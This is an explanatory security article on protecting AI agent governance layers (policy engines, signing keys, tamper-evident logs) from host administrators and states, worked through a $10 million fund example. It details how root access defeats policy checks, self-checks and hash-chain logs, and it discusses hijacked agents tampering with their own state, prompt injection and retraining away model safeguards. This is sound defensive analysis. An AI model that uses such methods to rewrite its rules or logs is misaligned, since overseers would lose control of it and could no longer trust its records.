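# Protecting self-governed AI systems from insiders and states that control the machine

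## Self-governed AI systems, root access and the attackers considered

A self-governed AI system contains its own rules, permission checks, keys and logs. Most are AI agents, in which a language model picks actions, such as sending an email or changing a database record, and ordinary software carries them out. Before each action, that software checks the request against written rules and records the decision. The rules are outside the model, so they still apply when a malicious email misleads it.

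All of this runs on a machine, the host. Its administrator, the host operator, may be the system's owner, an employee of the owner, or a cloud provider. To the host operator, the rules, keys and logs are ordinary files and running programs. Protecting the rules is therefore a separate problem from making them constrain the agent well, and a harder one.

### The Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as open-source software in April 2026, is a useful example because its public documentation describes the toolkit's limits fairly openly. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presents seven packages that attach to the frameworks developers already use to build agents. The project's home page, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, lists three questions the toolkit is meant to answer: whether an action is allowed, which agent did it, and whether anyone can prove what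 happened. The toolkit uses a policy check for the first, identity keys for the second and a log for the third.

For the policy check, a developer wraps each tool the agent can use so that every call goes first to a policy engine. The engine reads rules from a text file and allows the call, denies it, or holds it for approval. Microsoft's sample file denies any command that deletes data and holds outgoing email until the security team approves it. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, mosiddi (2026) shows a rule closer to banking practice, which requires two approvals for deletions and changes to production systems, with a 30-minute time limit. If the engine hits an error evaluating a rule, it denies the action. If no rules are loaded, it allows everything, and Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the dashboard may still show "governed".

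The identity keys use Ed25519, a common digital signature scheme. Each agent signs messages with its private key, and anyone can check the signatures with its public key. The toolkit ties both keys to an identifier and to a named human sponsor who answers for the agent. A valid signature proves that the signer had the private key, but not that the signer was the agent.

The log is a hash chain. A hash function, in this case SHA-256, turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one. Each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so that

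h(i) = SHA-256( entry i, h(i−1) ).

Editing, removing or reordering an entry in the middle of the log breaks the match at that point, and a verifier who recomputes the chain will notice. The log is therefore tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected but not prevented. The log's design record, Microsoft's *ADR-0017*, states that there is "No protection against a complete chain replacement" unless someone also publishes a fingerprint of the log elsewhere, which is called anchoring.

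According to Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, the fingerprint covers nine fields of a log entry, but version 1.0 leaves out the optional fields for the approver's identity and the version of the rules in force. Someone could therefore change the approver's name without breaking the chain. Microsoft plans to fix this in version 1.1. The log also records what the agent attempted and what the engine decided, but not whether the action succeeded.

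Policies, keys and logs are in standard file formats. On Unix-like systems, the toolkit sets the log file's permissions so that only its owner's account can read or write it. In the simplest deployment, the audit components run in the same process as the agent. Microsoft recommends this for development and testing, and a separate central service for production systems with many agents.

Microsoft's list of limitations classes the toolkit as "Application-layer middleware", not "OS kernel / hardware isolation", and advises users to put containers, network rules and access controls underneath it. This limitation is easy to overlook because the toolkit borrows its terms from those lower layers. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) defines four "rings", from "Ring 0 (Root)" to "Ring 3 (Sandbox)", named after the privilege levels of a processor. The toolkit assigns an agent to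 a ring largely by its trust score. Ring 2 requires a score above 0.60, and Ring 1 requires a score above 0.95 plus consensus. The rings are only labels in the toolkit's software, so they give the agent no processor privileges and do not restrict the machine's root user.

### An agent with a $10 million fund

Suppose an investment firm runs an agent that manages a $10 million fund. The agent holds the signing key that authorises payments. It needs two human approvals to pay more than $50,000, and it logs each decision.

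An invoice for $80,000 arrives, and the model proposes to pay it. The policy engine holds the payment because the amount is over the limit. Two officers of the firm review the invoice and approve the payment. The engine then lets the request through, and the software signs a payment order with the key. Entries are added to the log. The bank checks the signature, finds it valid and pays.

The bank sees only a signature, not the $50,000 rule. The rule binds the fund only if nothing can use the key without passing the check first, and both the key and the check are on the host.

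The rule also has a weakness unrelated to the host. Two hundred payments of $50,000 would empty the fund, and each would be within the limit. Microsoft lists this among the toolkit's limitations, because the engine evaluates each action separately and does not detect a harmful sequence of permitted actions. The firm can narrow the gap with better rules, such as a cap on the number of payments, but no rule in the file constrains a person who can edit it.

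### The layers beneath the agent

A computer is a stack of layers, and each layer depends on the ones below it. At the top is the application, which for the fund means the agent, the policy engine and the code that writes the log. Below it is the operating system, whose core, the kernel, controls which files and parts of memory each program may read. In a cloud data centre, the operating system usually runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. A hypervisor creates and controls these virtual machines. Firmware, the software stored in the machine's own chips, starts the computer and prepares the hardware. The bottom layer is the hardware itself, which includes the processor, memory, disks and the wires between them.

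Each layer of software controls the layers above it. The kernel can stop an application, read its memory or change its files, while the application can only request services from the kernel. The hypervisor has the same control over the kernel.

Root access is full administrative control of a machine's operating system. Here the term also covers control of the hypervisor, which gives at least as much power over the machine. File permissions, such as those on the toolkit's log, do not stop someone with root access from reading the key, rewriting the rules or replacing the whole agent.

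Engineers describe this dependence with the term "trusted computing base", which means the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" means only that the claim relies on them. A part of the base may deserve no trust, in which case the claim is worthless.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives an unusually full list of what must be trusted in an agent runtime comparable to Microsoft's. The list leaves out the language model and the documents it reads. This is the main achievement of such designs, since their guarantees no longer depend on the least predictable component. The list includes the runtime's own managers, the human who grants approvals, the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host's operating system. Zhang writes that an administrator "with direct database access can alter local evidence", so the administrator must be trusted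 too. For the fund, the claim "no payment above $50,000 without two approvals" would have to add the condition "provided that the administrator is honest".

### What there is to protect

Four properties matter, and a defence may supply one without the others.

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read a secret. The fund's most important secret is the signing key, because a thief who copies it can sign payments on any computer without further contact with the agent. Integrity means that nobody can change code or data without authority, including the $50,000 limit and the program the firm installed to enforce it.

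Freshness is the guarantee that data read back is the latest version written. Data can pass an integrity check without being fresh. Suppose the agent has a weekly budget and someone restores Monday's files on Friday. Every signature is still valid, but the agent has no record of what it has spent since Monday and may spend the budget again.

Liveness is the guarantee that a system keeps running and that its messages arrive. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) defines it more narrowly, for a control layer of the same general type, as the guarantee that every submitted action eventually gets a decision. When that layer crashes or loses its connection, the decision defaults to denial or, in some configurations, to a delay. This is the safe choice for a payment system, but anyone who can interrupt the checker can then stop the fund from making payments. If the fund has to meet a deadline, that may be all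 an attacker wants.

### Five attackers

Attackers differ above all in the access they have. The following ladder runs from the least to the most.

| Attacker | Starting position | At the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker | Can send data to the system, but has no account on it | A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions for the model |
| Insider without root | Has legitimate access and misuses it, or has lost control of it to someone else | A payments officer approves false invoices |
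| Host administrator | Has root on the host | A systems engineer at the firm or at its cloud provider |
| Holder of the physical machine | Can open, probe or remove the hardware | A data-centre technician, or a thief |
| State | Has a government's money, staff, legal power and time | An intelligence service recruits the engineer or puts legal pressure on the provider |

The toolkit offers some protection against the first two. A policy check can stop a payment prompted by hidden instructions, and requiring two approvals stops one dishonest officer, though not two who collude.

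This order is only approximate. A thief with a stolen server may have no password for it, and an administrator may work far from the machine. An administrator is usually an insider too, but with far more power than a payments officer. A remote attacker who gains root through a flaw in the operating system has the same power over the agent as a host administrator, even if everyone at the firm is honest. A defence that ignores host administrators therefore relies on remote attackers failing to gain root, as well as on the honesty of staff.

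### The honest host in published threat models

A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do and which attacks a defence does not address. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* examines the agent's boundaries with humans, other agents, tools, and the platform that builds and deploys the software. It lists log tampering as a risk and offers the hash chain as one of the defences. It does not consider the host's administrator as an attacker, even in its list of residual risks.

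Several research papers from 2026 state their assumptions about the host more explicitly. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that asks permission before an agent touches local files or runs commands. Its non-goals include protection from "a fully compromised host system" and from a kernel or user account that an attacker has taken over. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) examines what a hijacked agent can do to its own stored state and how far the operating system can prevent it. Its threat model states "We trust the OS kernel and the defense infrastructure" and excludes direct access to the host. The version of Fatmi's design that runs inside the agent's own software "assumes host integrity".

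*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) goes further and counts insiders with elevated authority among the adversaries. It still assumes that the component that makes policy decisions is inside the trust boundary, so it covers a manager who abuses the agent but not an engineer who tampers with the policy server. It leaves hardware integrity to confidential computing, the field that builds enclaves to shield programs from the host's own administrator.

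Such exclusions change the meaning of test results. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, ran 1,600 legitimate and adversarial messages through OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent gateway, and through two hardened versions of it. The hardened versions compare the changes an agent made with the changes its log reports. An unrecorded change suggests that the agent got around the check, while a record of a change that never happened suggests a forged log. OpenClaw detected none of the discrepancies, and the hardened versions detected all of them with no false alarms. However, Metere's adversary controls only the text that the system processes and "may not compromise the host process, the trust root, the audit-log filesystem". The results therefore apply only to the weakest kind of attacker, because the experiment did not test an administrator who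 can alter both the log and the program that checks it.

An engineer can have good reasons to write such an exclusion. Every agent is exposed to remote attackers because agents constantly read untrusted text, and a defence against those attackers is useful even if it stops nobody else. Security engineers also divide the work by layer. Metere assigns the excluded attacks to process isolation, certified cryptography and storage that cannot be rewritten, and Tallam argues that exclusions "sharpen the architecture's claim". Sometimes the host operator is not an enemy. Agentao is meant for a user's own computer, and one of its aims is to keep the host in control of the agent, so protecting the agent from its host would defeat the purpose. A program that runs on top of an operating system also cannot soundly promise protection from that system, and it is better to say so than to imply otherwise.

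None of this helps the fund much, because its administrator is not its owner and $10 million gives the administrator a motive to attack it. The exclusion is reasonable in the paper, but a buyer would be wrong to assume that "tamper-evident", or Fatmi's "non-bypassable", applies to every attacker.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) presents a design for agents that submit jobs to supercomputers through a gateway machine. Its threat model includes a compromised gateway host: "Any control that lives only on this host is assumed ..." The design therefore runs a supervisor alongside each of the job's processes on the computing machines, and relies on a hardware component there whose key never leaves the device. The threat model excludes physical attacks on that component.

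## Why software cannot defend itself against its own machine

Suppose the engineer who administers the investment firm's server decides to rob the $10 million fund. With root access, the engineer can access the agent's rules, keys and logs. The engineer could attack in several ways, which differ mainly in the evidence they leave for an auditor.

### What root access allows

The simplest attack is to copy the signing key, which is in the machine's memory whenever the agent's software signs a payment order. The engineer can then sign orders on another computer, and those orders do not appear in the fund's log. The copied key still works after the server is repaired, so the firm has to replace the key and get the bank to stop accepting the old one.

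The engineer could change the rules instead. The $50,000 limit is a line in a text file, so anyone who can edit the file can raise the limit, let one payment through and put the old line back, all while the policy engine works as its developers intended.

The engineer can also bypass the check without changing the rule file. The engine's decision, allow or deny, is a value in memory that other code acts on. The engineer can alter that code so that it signs the payment regardless of the decision. An auditor who compares the rule file with the firm's approved copy will find no difference.

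Replacing the model is slower but harder to recognise as an attack. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are also stored in a file on the host. A substitute model could propose $40,000 payments to a company the engineer owns, and each would pass the policy check. To an outsider, the payments might look like bad judgement by the original model.

Whoever controls the machine can feed the agent false inputs without changing the system. The agent learns the date, the bank balance and the officers' decisions only from data that the machine passes to it. If the engineer forges two approvals, the agent will pay the $80,000 invoice even though no one has altered it or its rules.

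Some firms keep signing keys in a separate hardware device that signs on request and never releases the key. The engineer cannot copy the key but can still send the device a payment order to sign, because the device cannot verify whether the request came from the agent.

### Checks that run on the machine they check

A program can try to detect tampering by computing a checksum of its own code and stopping if the result differs from a stored value. This catches accidental damage and clumsy changes, but an engineer who controls the machine can defeat it by replacing the stored value, removing the comparison, or giving the checksum routine a clean copy of the code to read while an altered copy runs.

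The developer could add a second routine to check the first, and a third to check the second. Each addition gives the engineer more work, but the series has to end somewhere, and nothing checks the last routine. This is the regress argument. The machine computes the result of every check, so whoever controls the machine can choose the result.

Moving the questioner elsewhere does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose an auditor in another building sends the agent a random number and asks for a fingerprint of that number combined with the agent's code. The code, data and keys that the honest program would use to compute its reply are all on the host, so the engineer can keep an untouched copy of that program to answer the auditor while a different program manages the money. A correct reply proves only that the host has a copy of the honest program. Adding more secrets to the program does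 not help, because the host has those too.

The auditor could also time the reply, since a doctored program may take longer to produce the right answer. But this works only if the auditor knows exactly which processor is computing the reply and that no faster machine is involved, and the engineer controls both.

The regress argument does not apply to evidence that the host cannot produce. If the bank's own computers checked for signatures from two officers, made with keys on the officers' own phones, the engineer would gain nothing by editing the rule file on the server, because neither the check nor the keys would be there.

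Disk encryption protects the files on a server that is stolen while switched off. But a running agent has to read its own files, so the decryption key must be in memory. An administrator of the operating system or the hypervisor can read the key there, or read the files after the system has decrypted them. If the server must restart without anyone typing a password, it also has to obtain the key by itself, and an administrator can obtain it the same way.

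*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) makes a parallel argument about institutions. A football team that officiates its own match has no referee, and in Sawaf's view, a company that oversees its own AI on the same computers that run the AI is not governing it. Sawaf proposes a "judgment layer" that is connected to the running system but structurally outside it.

This argument depends on the meaning of "governance", and it is too strong when applied to software. A check that an administrator can defeat may still stop a remote attacker. Sawaf's external layer would also run on a machine with an administrator. Separating the two machines helps if their administrators have different interests, but the second administrator still has to be honest.

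### Hiding a secret inside a program

The attacks on self-checks assume that the engineer can work out what the code does. Obfuscation is meant to prevent this by rewriting a program so that it behaves identically but nobody can understand it. With a perfect obfuscator, the firm could build the signing key into a program and give the program to the engineer without revealing the key. In practice, attackers have broken many attempts at obfuscation, including the scrambling system for DVDs (Barak, 2016, *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*).

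In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* whether perfect obfuscation could exist even in theory. They required the obfuscated program to compute the same function as the original and to be at most polynomially larger and slower. It also had to be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an attacker can efficiently compute from the code, the attacker could also compute by running the program on chosen inputs and observing the outputs.

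Formally, let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P. For every efficient attacker A who reads O(P) and answers a yes-or-no question about P, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only run P, such that

| Pr[ A(O(P)) = 1 ] − Pr[ S^P = 1 ] | ≤ ε.

Here 1 means "yes", S^P means that S can run P but cannot see its code, and ε shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the program gets longer. In other words, reading the program's code gives almost no advantage over running it.

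Barak and his co-authors proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020), which extends the negative result to quantum obfuscators, notes that the original proof relies on point functions. These return zero on every input except one. The construction takes two long random strings, a and b, and uses them to define a program C and a tester D:

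C(x) = b if x = a, and 0 otherwise;

D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise.

The tester D takes another program's code as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. C returns b on input a, so an attacker who has C's code can give it to D and get 1. If C is replaced by a program Z that always returns 0, D returns 0. The attacker can therefore tell C from Z without understanding the code of either. Obfuscating C doesn't prevent this, because the obfuscated version must still return b on input a, and D tests only behaviour.

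Seeing the code lets an attacker tell C from Z, but an attacker who can only run C and D has almost no chance of doing so. C looks exactly like Z unless the attacker tries a. If a is 128 bits long, a billion billion attempts have about a 3 × 10⁻²¹ chance of finding it. Getting a 1 from D is just as hard, because the attacker would have to submit a program that returns b on input a, and that means guessing b.

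The proof then joins C and D into one program with a switch that selects between them. Anyone who has the code of the joint program, obfuscated or not, can set the switch to get a working copy of C and then feed that copy to D. When the programs are circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length, D may be too small to take in a description of the joint program. The full proof solves this with encryption that lets the attacker feed the program to D in pieces. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

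The result holds even if the obfuscator is slow and the obfuscated program occasionally makes errors. Barak and colleagues also constructed digital signature schemes that meet the standard definition of security, but anyone who has a program that signs with the secret key, however it is written, can compute the key from it. If the fund used such a scheme, obfuscating the signing program would not protect the key.

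### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a universal obfuscator, but it does not prove that every program is impossible to hide. Its counterexample is, in the paper's words, "somewhat contrived". Cryptographers have since built virtual black boxes for several narrow classes of program, including point functions, which, like a password check, give a positive answer to only one input. The program C can therefore be hidden on its own, but not in combination with D.

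Barak and colleagues showed that, under widely believed assumptions, the problem remains even among simple programs. Their counterexample fits into circuits with a fixed number of layers, and a class of programs too simple to contain it would also exclude many programs that cryptographers want to hide.

The same 2001 paper proposed a weaker goal, now known as indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. At first this seems of little use for hiding a key, because proving the key safe would apparently require an equivalent program that does not reveal it. Barak asks why anyone who had such a program would not have used it in the first place.

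The weaker goal still proved very useful. In 2013 Garg, Gentry and four colleagues published the first candidate construction and used it to build functional encryption, in which a key decrypts only messages that meet a chosen condition. Other cryptographers then recovered many, though not all, of the applications they had wanted from virtual black boxes. The one early implementation Barak knew of turned a circuit of 16 OR gates, each combining just two bits, into 31 gigabytes. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai gave much stronger grounds for believing that such obfuscation can exist, with a construction based on well-studied mathematical assumptions, but they did not address how to make it fast.

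Progress on the weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, also strengthened the case against the original goal of virtual black boxes. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, then many families of ordinary cryptographic programs cannot be virtual black boxes against an attacker who has certain extra information. These families include all encryption algorithms and randomised signature schemes that generate their random values pseudo-randomly. The extra information need only depend on the publicly known type of program, not on the particular key. These programs are much closer to the fund's signing program than the contrived example of 2001 was, but the result does not mean that an attacker could recover the key from every obfuscated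 signing program.

### Using a key without seeing it

Even a perfect obfuscator could not hide what a program does. Barak gives the example of a program that prints its owner's credit card number when someone enters 0. However well the code is obfuscated, entering 0 still prints the number. Similarly, if the fund's program signs any payment order it receives, the engineer can get a payment signed by running the program, without extracting the key.

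The firm could do better by putting the rule inside the obfuscated program with the key, instead of in the text file. The program would sign a payment above $50,000 only if the request came with valid signatures from two officers, whose keys are on their phones. The engineer could then neither remove the rule nor forge the approvals, and so could not make the $80,000 payment.

The engineer could still drain the fund in payments of $50,000. A weekly cap would require a record of past payments, but the obfuscators in Barak's survey hide functions that turn an input into an output and keep no memory. The record would have to be stored outside the program, on a disk the engineer controls, and the engineer could supply an old copy each time.

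### Safeguards inside the model's weights

Developers also try to build safeguards into the model itself, but someone who has the weights can retrain it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that as few as 16 steps of further training could restore dangerous knowledge that leading methods had removed from a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data worked better. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of that material, but could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Neither approach would protect the fund, because the engineer can replace the whole model.

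### What an honest kernel can and cannot stop

The situation is different when the attacker controls the agent but not the machine. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (July 2026) studies this case and assumes that the kernel can be trusted. In its setup, the monitoring tools and backups run under a separate account that the hijacked agent cannot access.

The study divides an agent's files into instructions, configuration and memory. It classifies attacks by the type of file, the operation (modifying, adding, deleting or blocking access) and the size of the change. The researchers turned the resulting 23 categories into 43 concrete file operations. They recorded a simplified version of OpenClaw doing coding, research, operations and general office tasks, then inserted the attacks into the recordings.

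Locking files works well where the agent has no reason to write to them. Making the instructions and configuration read-only blocked 61% of the cells, and the coding and research agents lost nothing. The operations agent often edits its own configuration, and only 11% of its normal writes to its own files still went through. Locking the memory files as well blocked every attack and every legitimate update.

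For files that must stay writable, the researchers built a detector that learns the usual size and timing of changes to each file and flags those more than two standard deviations from normal. In 11 of the 23 cells, it caught at least 80% of attacks in every type of work. In eight more, the detection rate fell to between 50% and 80% in at least one type of work. In the remaining four, all small changes to memory files, it missed more than half the attacks in at least one type of work. For example, it caught only 27% of attacks that changed the operations agent's memory by four bytes or fewer.

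The operating system cannot distinguish these four from normal work because it has access only to the file operation, not its meaning. An agent that records a supplier's new account number and a hijacked agent that records a thief's both write a few bytes to the same file. A stricter monitor that flagged every change caught all the attacks, but it also flagged 84% of legitimate writes on average. The statistical detector also raised false alarms, on 8% of legitimate events for the operations agent and 36% for the coding agent, for which it had little training data.

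The study recommends combining read-only instructions and configuration with the detector and frequent backups. At the study's own 80% threshold, this combination closed 21 of the 23 cells for the research agent but only 17 for the operations agent, so the study's claim that it closes all but the four cells is somewhat overstated. Restoring a backup repaired the damage whenever the system had detected the attack, unless the attack had also deleted the backups.

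An uncompromised kernel gives a self-governed system a lot of protection, and the remaining problem is mostly judging what a change means. But all of this protection depends on the attacker not having root. With root, the fund's engineer could unlock the read-only files, stop the detector and alter the backups, and would not need to disguise a four-byte change as normal work.

### Governable AI and the component it must trust

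*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) claims provable safety against an AI with the worst possible intentions, unlimited intelligence and full knowledge of the system's design and source code. The proposed defence is a small program, the rule enforcement module, which checks every command before it reaches the equipment the AI operates.

The main example is a self-driving car. The AI runs on one device, and the module on a separate controller connected to the steering and brakes. If a command breaks a rule, the module replaces it with a safe command or with no action. Officials sign the rules on an offline computer, using a private key that never leaves a chip in a USB stick. Developers sign the module in the same way on another offline computer. The controller contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that helps verify each piece of software as the machine starts.

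The proof shows that only the approved module and the approved rules can run. Let R be the approved module and m the module that the controller is about to load. The controller loads m only if

verify( sign( hash(R), private key ), public key ) = hash(m).

Verifying a signature with the matching public key recovers what the signer signed, so the left side equals hash(R). The proof also assumes that two different programs never have the same hash, so m = R. The same reasoning applies to the rules. Wang and colleagues then assume that humans can write rules under which every resulting command is acceptable, and conclude that every command reaching the brakes is acceptable.

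The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the controller makes this comparison and acts on the result, and the engineer would attack that step. In its analysis of attacks, the paper reduces those that bypass the module to attacks on the operating system, and says that the trusted computing platform (the TPM and its associated software) protects both the operating system and the module. It says the platform can also protect itself as long as nobody attacks the hardware. This analysis therefore also depends on a component whose integrity the proof assumes.

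A signature check at loading time is also not enough to support the conclusion, because it establishes which program the controller loaded but not that the program's memory stays unchanged while it runs. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the operating system to change that memory, every signature will still be valid.

The experiments do not fill this gap. In one, GPT-4o-mini planned routes on small grid maps and succeeded 90% of the time on the smallest maps and 10% on the largest. Both rates rose to 100% when the module rejected illegal moves and asked for another attempt, which shows that the rules are useful when the module works. In other tests, the controller refused to run an altered module or read an altered rule file, and it stopped a malicious process from opening the connection to the equipment. Wang and colleagues write that this last block holds "regardless of UID, permissions,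 or root privileges". But the block is a small program that an administrator loads into the kernel, and they did not test what happens when an administrator removes it.

In the threat model, the attacker is an AI with unlimited skill but limited access. It is on a different device from the module, has no physical access to the hardware and does not administer the controller, so it corresponds to the remote attacker among the five described earlier. The design has merit against this attacker because a separate controller with a small, fixed program is much easier to verify than the AI. If the fund adopted the design, the payment rules and the signing key would move to a separate controller, and the firm would have to decide who administers that controller.

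## What a log can still prove after the host is taken

If the engineer robs the fund, the firm will need its log to work out what happened and to convince the bank or a court. But the log is on the engineer's server, and the engineer would want to change it to hide the theft. Cryptography can limit which changes go unnoticed, but it cannot stop the engineer from making them.

### Hash chains and full rewrites

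The simplest protection is the hash chain that Microsoft's toolkit uses. A hash function H computes each fingerprint h(i) from record i and the previous fingerprint, h(i−1).

Suppose the log has 500 entries and entry 200 records the $80,000 payment. If the engineer changes only the amount, the record no longer matches h(200), and a verifier will notice. But H involves no secret, so the engineer can also recompute every fingerprint from h(200) to h(500) in a fraction of a second, and the new chain is as valid as the old one. Deleting the last 20 entries is even easier, because the other 480 already form a valid chain.

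Developers of agent logs have started to test for this difference. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) separates a "local" adversary, who edits files, from a "full-rewrite" adversary, who recomputes the log's chain of fingerprints. Dos Santos's tool runs AI agents that look for security holes, and its log passed tests for altered, removed and reordered records. The log was rated only "partial" because the tool does not yet anchor its fingerprints anywhere else.

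*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a system that screens AI-generated plans for editing human genomes and allows, flags or refuses each one. The paper calls the system's log "tamper-evident" in its abstract, but acknowledges in its threat model that one administrator controls both the log and the verifier, and can cut the log short, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. The chain therefore detects accidental corruption and tampering by people without special privileges, "but not a privileged rewrite".

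BioFirewall can mix a secret key into the chain, which stops someone who can write to the log but does not have the key, but the fund's engineer could read the key from the machine's memory. BioFirewall's verifier can also compare the log with a final fingerprint and an entry count stored elsewhere. This would reveal whether the log had been rewritten or cut short, but whoever deploys the system has to find a separate place to keep the fingerprint and count.

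Moving the log off the agent's machine helps against a hijacked agent. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the permission checks and the log on a separate gateway for which the agent has no credentials. But the gateway also has an administrator, and Kodathala notes that if someone with privileged access rewrites the whole log, the change can be detected only with an external anchor.

### Keys that the host erases

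An intruder who can read the log's current key may still be unable to forge old entries if the keys for those entries no longer exist. This property is called forward security. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log that relies on it.

The host and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A(0). For each entry, the host computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody can produce without the key:

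tag(i) = MAC( A(i), h(i) ).

The host then computes the next key,

A(i+1) = H( A(i) ),

and erases A(i). Nobody knows a practical way to run H backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry t finds A(t+1) but cannot recover A(t) or any earlier key. The trusted machine can compute all the keys from A(0) and check the tags. Because h(i) depends on every earlier entry, one valid tag confirms the whole log up to that point. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry under a key derived from A(i), so the intruder cannot read the old entries either.

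The intruder can still delete entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent this, and that it takes a medium that cannot be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. But the intruder cannot write replacements. If the intruder cuts the log after entry 480, writing a new entry 481 would require A(481), which the host has already erased. The log will then end without the closing record that the host writes when it ends a log properly, and the trusted machine will detect this at its next check.

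An entry is exposed if the intruder arrives after the host has written it but before the host has erased its key. Anyone who has the key A(0) can forge the entire log.

This is a serious problem for the fund, whose engineer has had root from the first day. An engineer who copied A(0) in January, or who has an old snapshot of the server's memory, can compute every later key and rewrite the log from that point on. Forward security protects the fund against a remote attacker who gains root on Friday, and against an administrator who turns dishonest on Friday and has no old keys. It does not protect against an administrator who saved an old key or memory snapshot.

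Most Linux distributions already include a forward-secure log. Their standard logging system, journald, can seal its entries at regular intervals and then destroy the key. *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (Dörre and Ottenhues) gives an example with 15-minute intervals, in which an intruder who breaks in at 8:35 can still alter a message from 8:32 because its interval has not ended.

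Dörre and Ottenhues also found two flaws that had been in journald since it introduced sealing in 2012. An intruder could forge entries for any time in the past, because the verification tool did not check whether an old entry had been sealed with a later key. An intruder could also remove entries undetected, because the tool did not check that the sealed intervals were continuous. The cryptographic components were sound. The developers of systemd, which includes journald, have merged fixes for both flaws.

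### Anchoring and Agent Flight Recorder

Anchoring works even against an administrator who has kept every key. At regular intervals, the host sends the log's latest fingerprint to a place the administrator does not control. The fingerprint is 32 bytes long but depends on every entry up to that point, so if someone later changes any of those entries, the log will no longer match it.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and measured a system of this kind for AI agents. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed as a result. The log of Microsoft's toolkit does not record what changed.

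The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into epochs, usually of 100 events. For each epoch it builds a Merkle tree, which hashes the events' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint, the root, is left. An auditor can confirm that a particular event was among the 100 with only seven other hashes, without seeing the other events. The recorder then combines the root M(t) of epoch t with the result for the previous epoch,

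R(t) = H( M(t), R(t−1) ),

and publishes R(t) on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions and counted how often the verifier noticed.

| Change to the log | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
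| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later event could reveal them. The middle column overstates the protection Merkle trees give without anchors, since the trees are also on the host and an intruder with root could rebuild them along with the chain. Only the last row tests an altered log that is internally consistent, and only anchoring detected the alteration.

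The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) likewise reports that a tamper-evident log in the operating system's kernel stays practical under heavy load. The cost of anchoring depends on the blockchain. For 100,000 events in epochs of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions in batches and settles them on Ethereum. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees.

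### Ten unanchored entries

Suppose the fund's agent writes one log entry a minute and anchors the log every ten minutes. The 2:00 anchor covers every entry through 2:00. An intruder gains root at 2:10, after the host writes that minute's entry but before it sends the next anchor. The ten entries from 2:01 to 2:10 are unanchored.

If the log is only a hash chain, the intruder can rewrite all ten entries and then send the 2:10 anchor for the false version. Nobody outside the host would have anything to compare it with. Agent Flight Recorder has no evolving key, so the intruder could rewrite the ten entries undetected unless a copy had already left the host.

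With Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the host has already erased the keys for the first nine entries, and for the tenth as well if it finished that step. The intruder cannot alter or replace these entries, or insert a backdated entry among them. The intruder can delete them, but the trusted machine will then detect that entries are missing, though not what they contained. This protection covers the minutes just before the takeover, when entries are most likely to contain traces of the break-in. If the intruder is the engineer with a copy of A(0), however, they can forge any of the ten entries except those that were anchored.

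Anchoring a log entry makes changes to it detectable but doesn't prevent them. If the engineer wipes the disk, the 2:00 anchor still proves that a log existed, but nobody can reconstruct the log from the fingerprint stored in the anchor.

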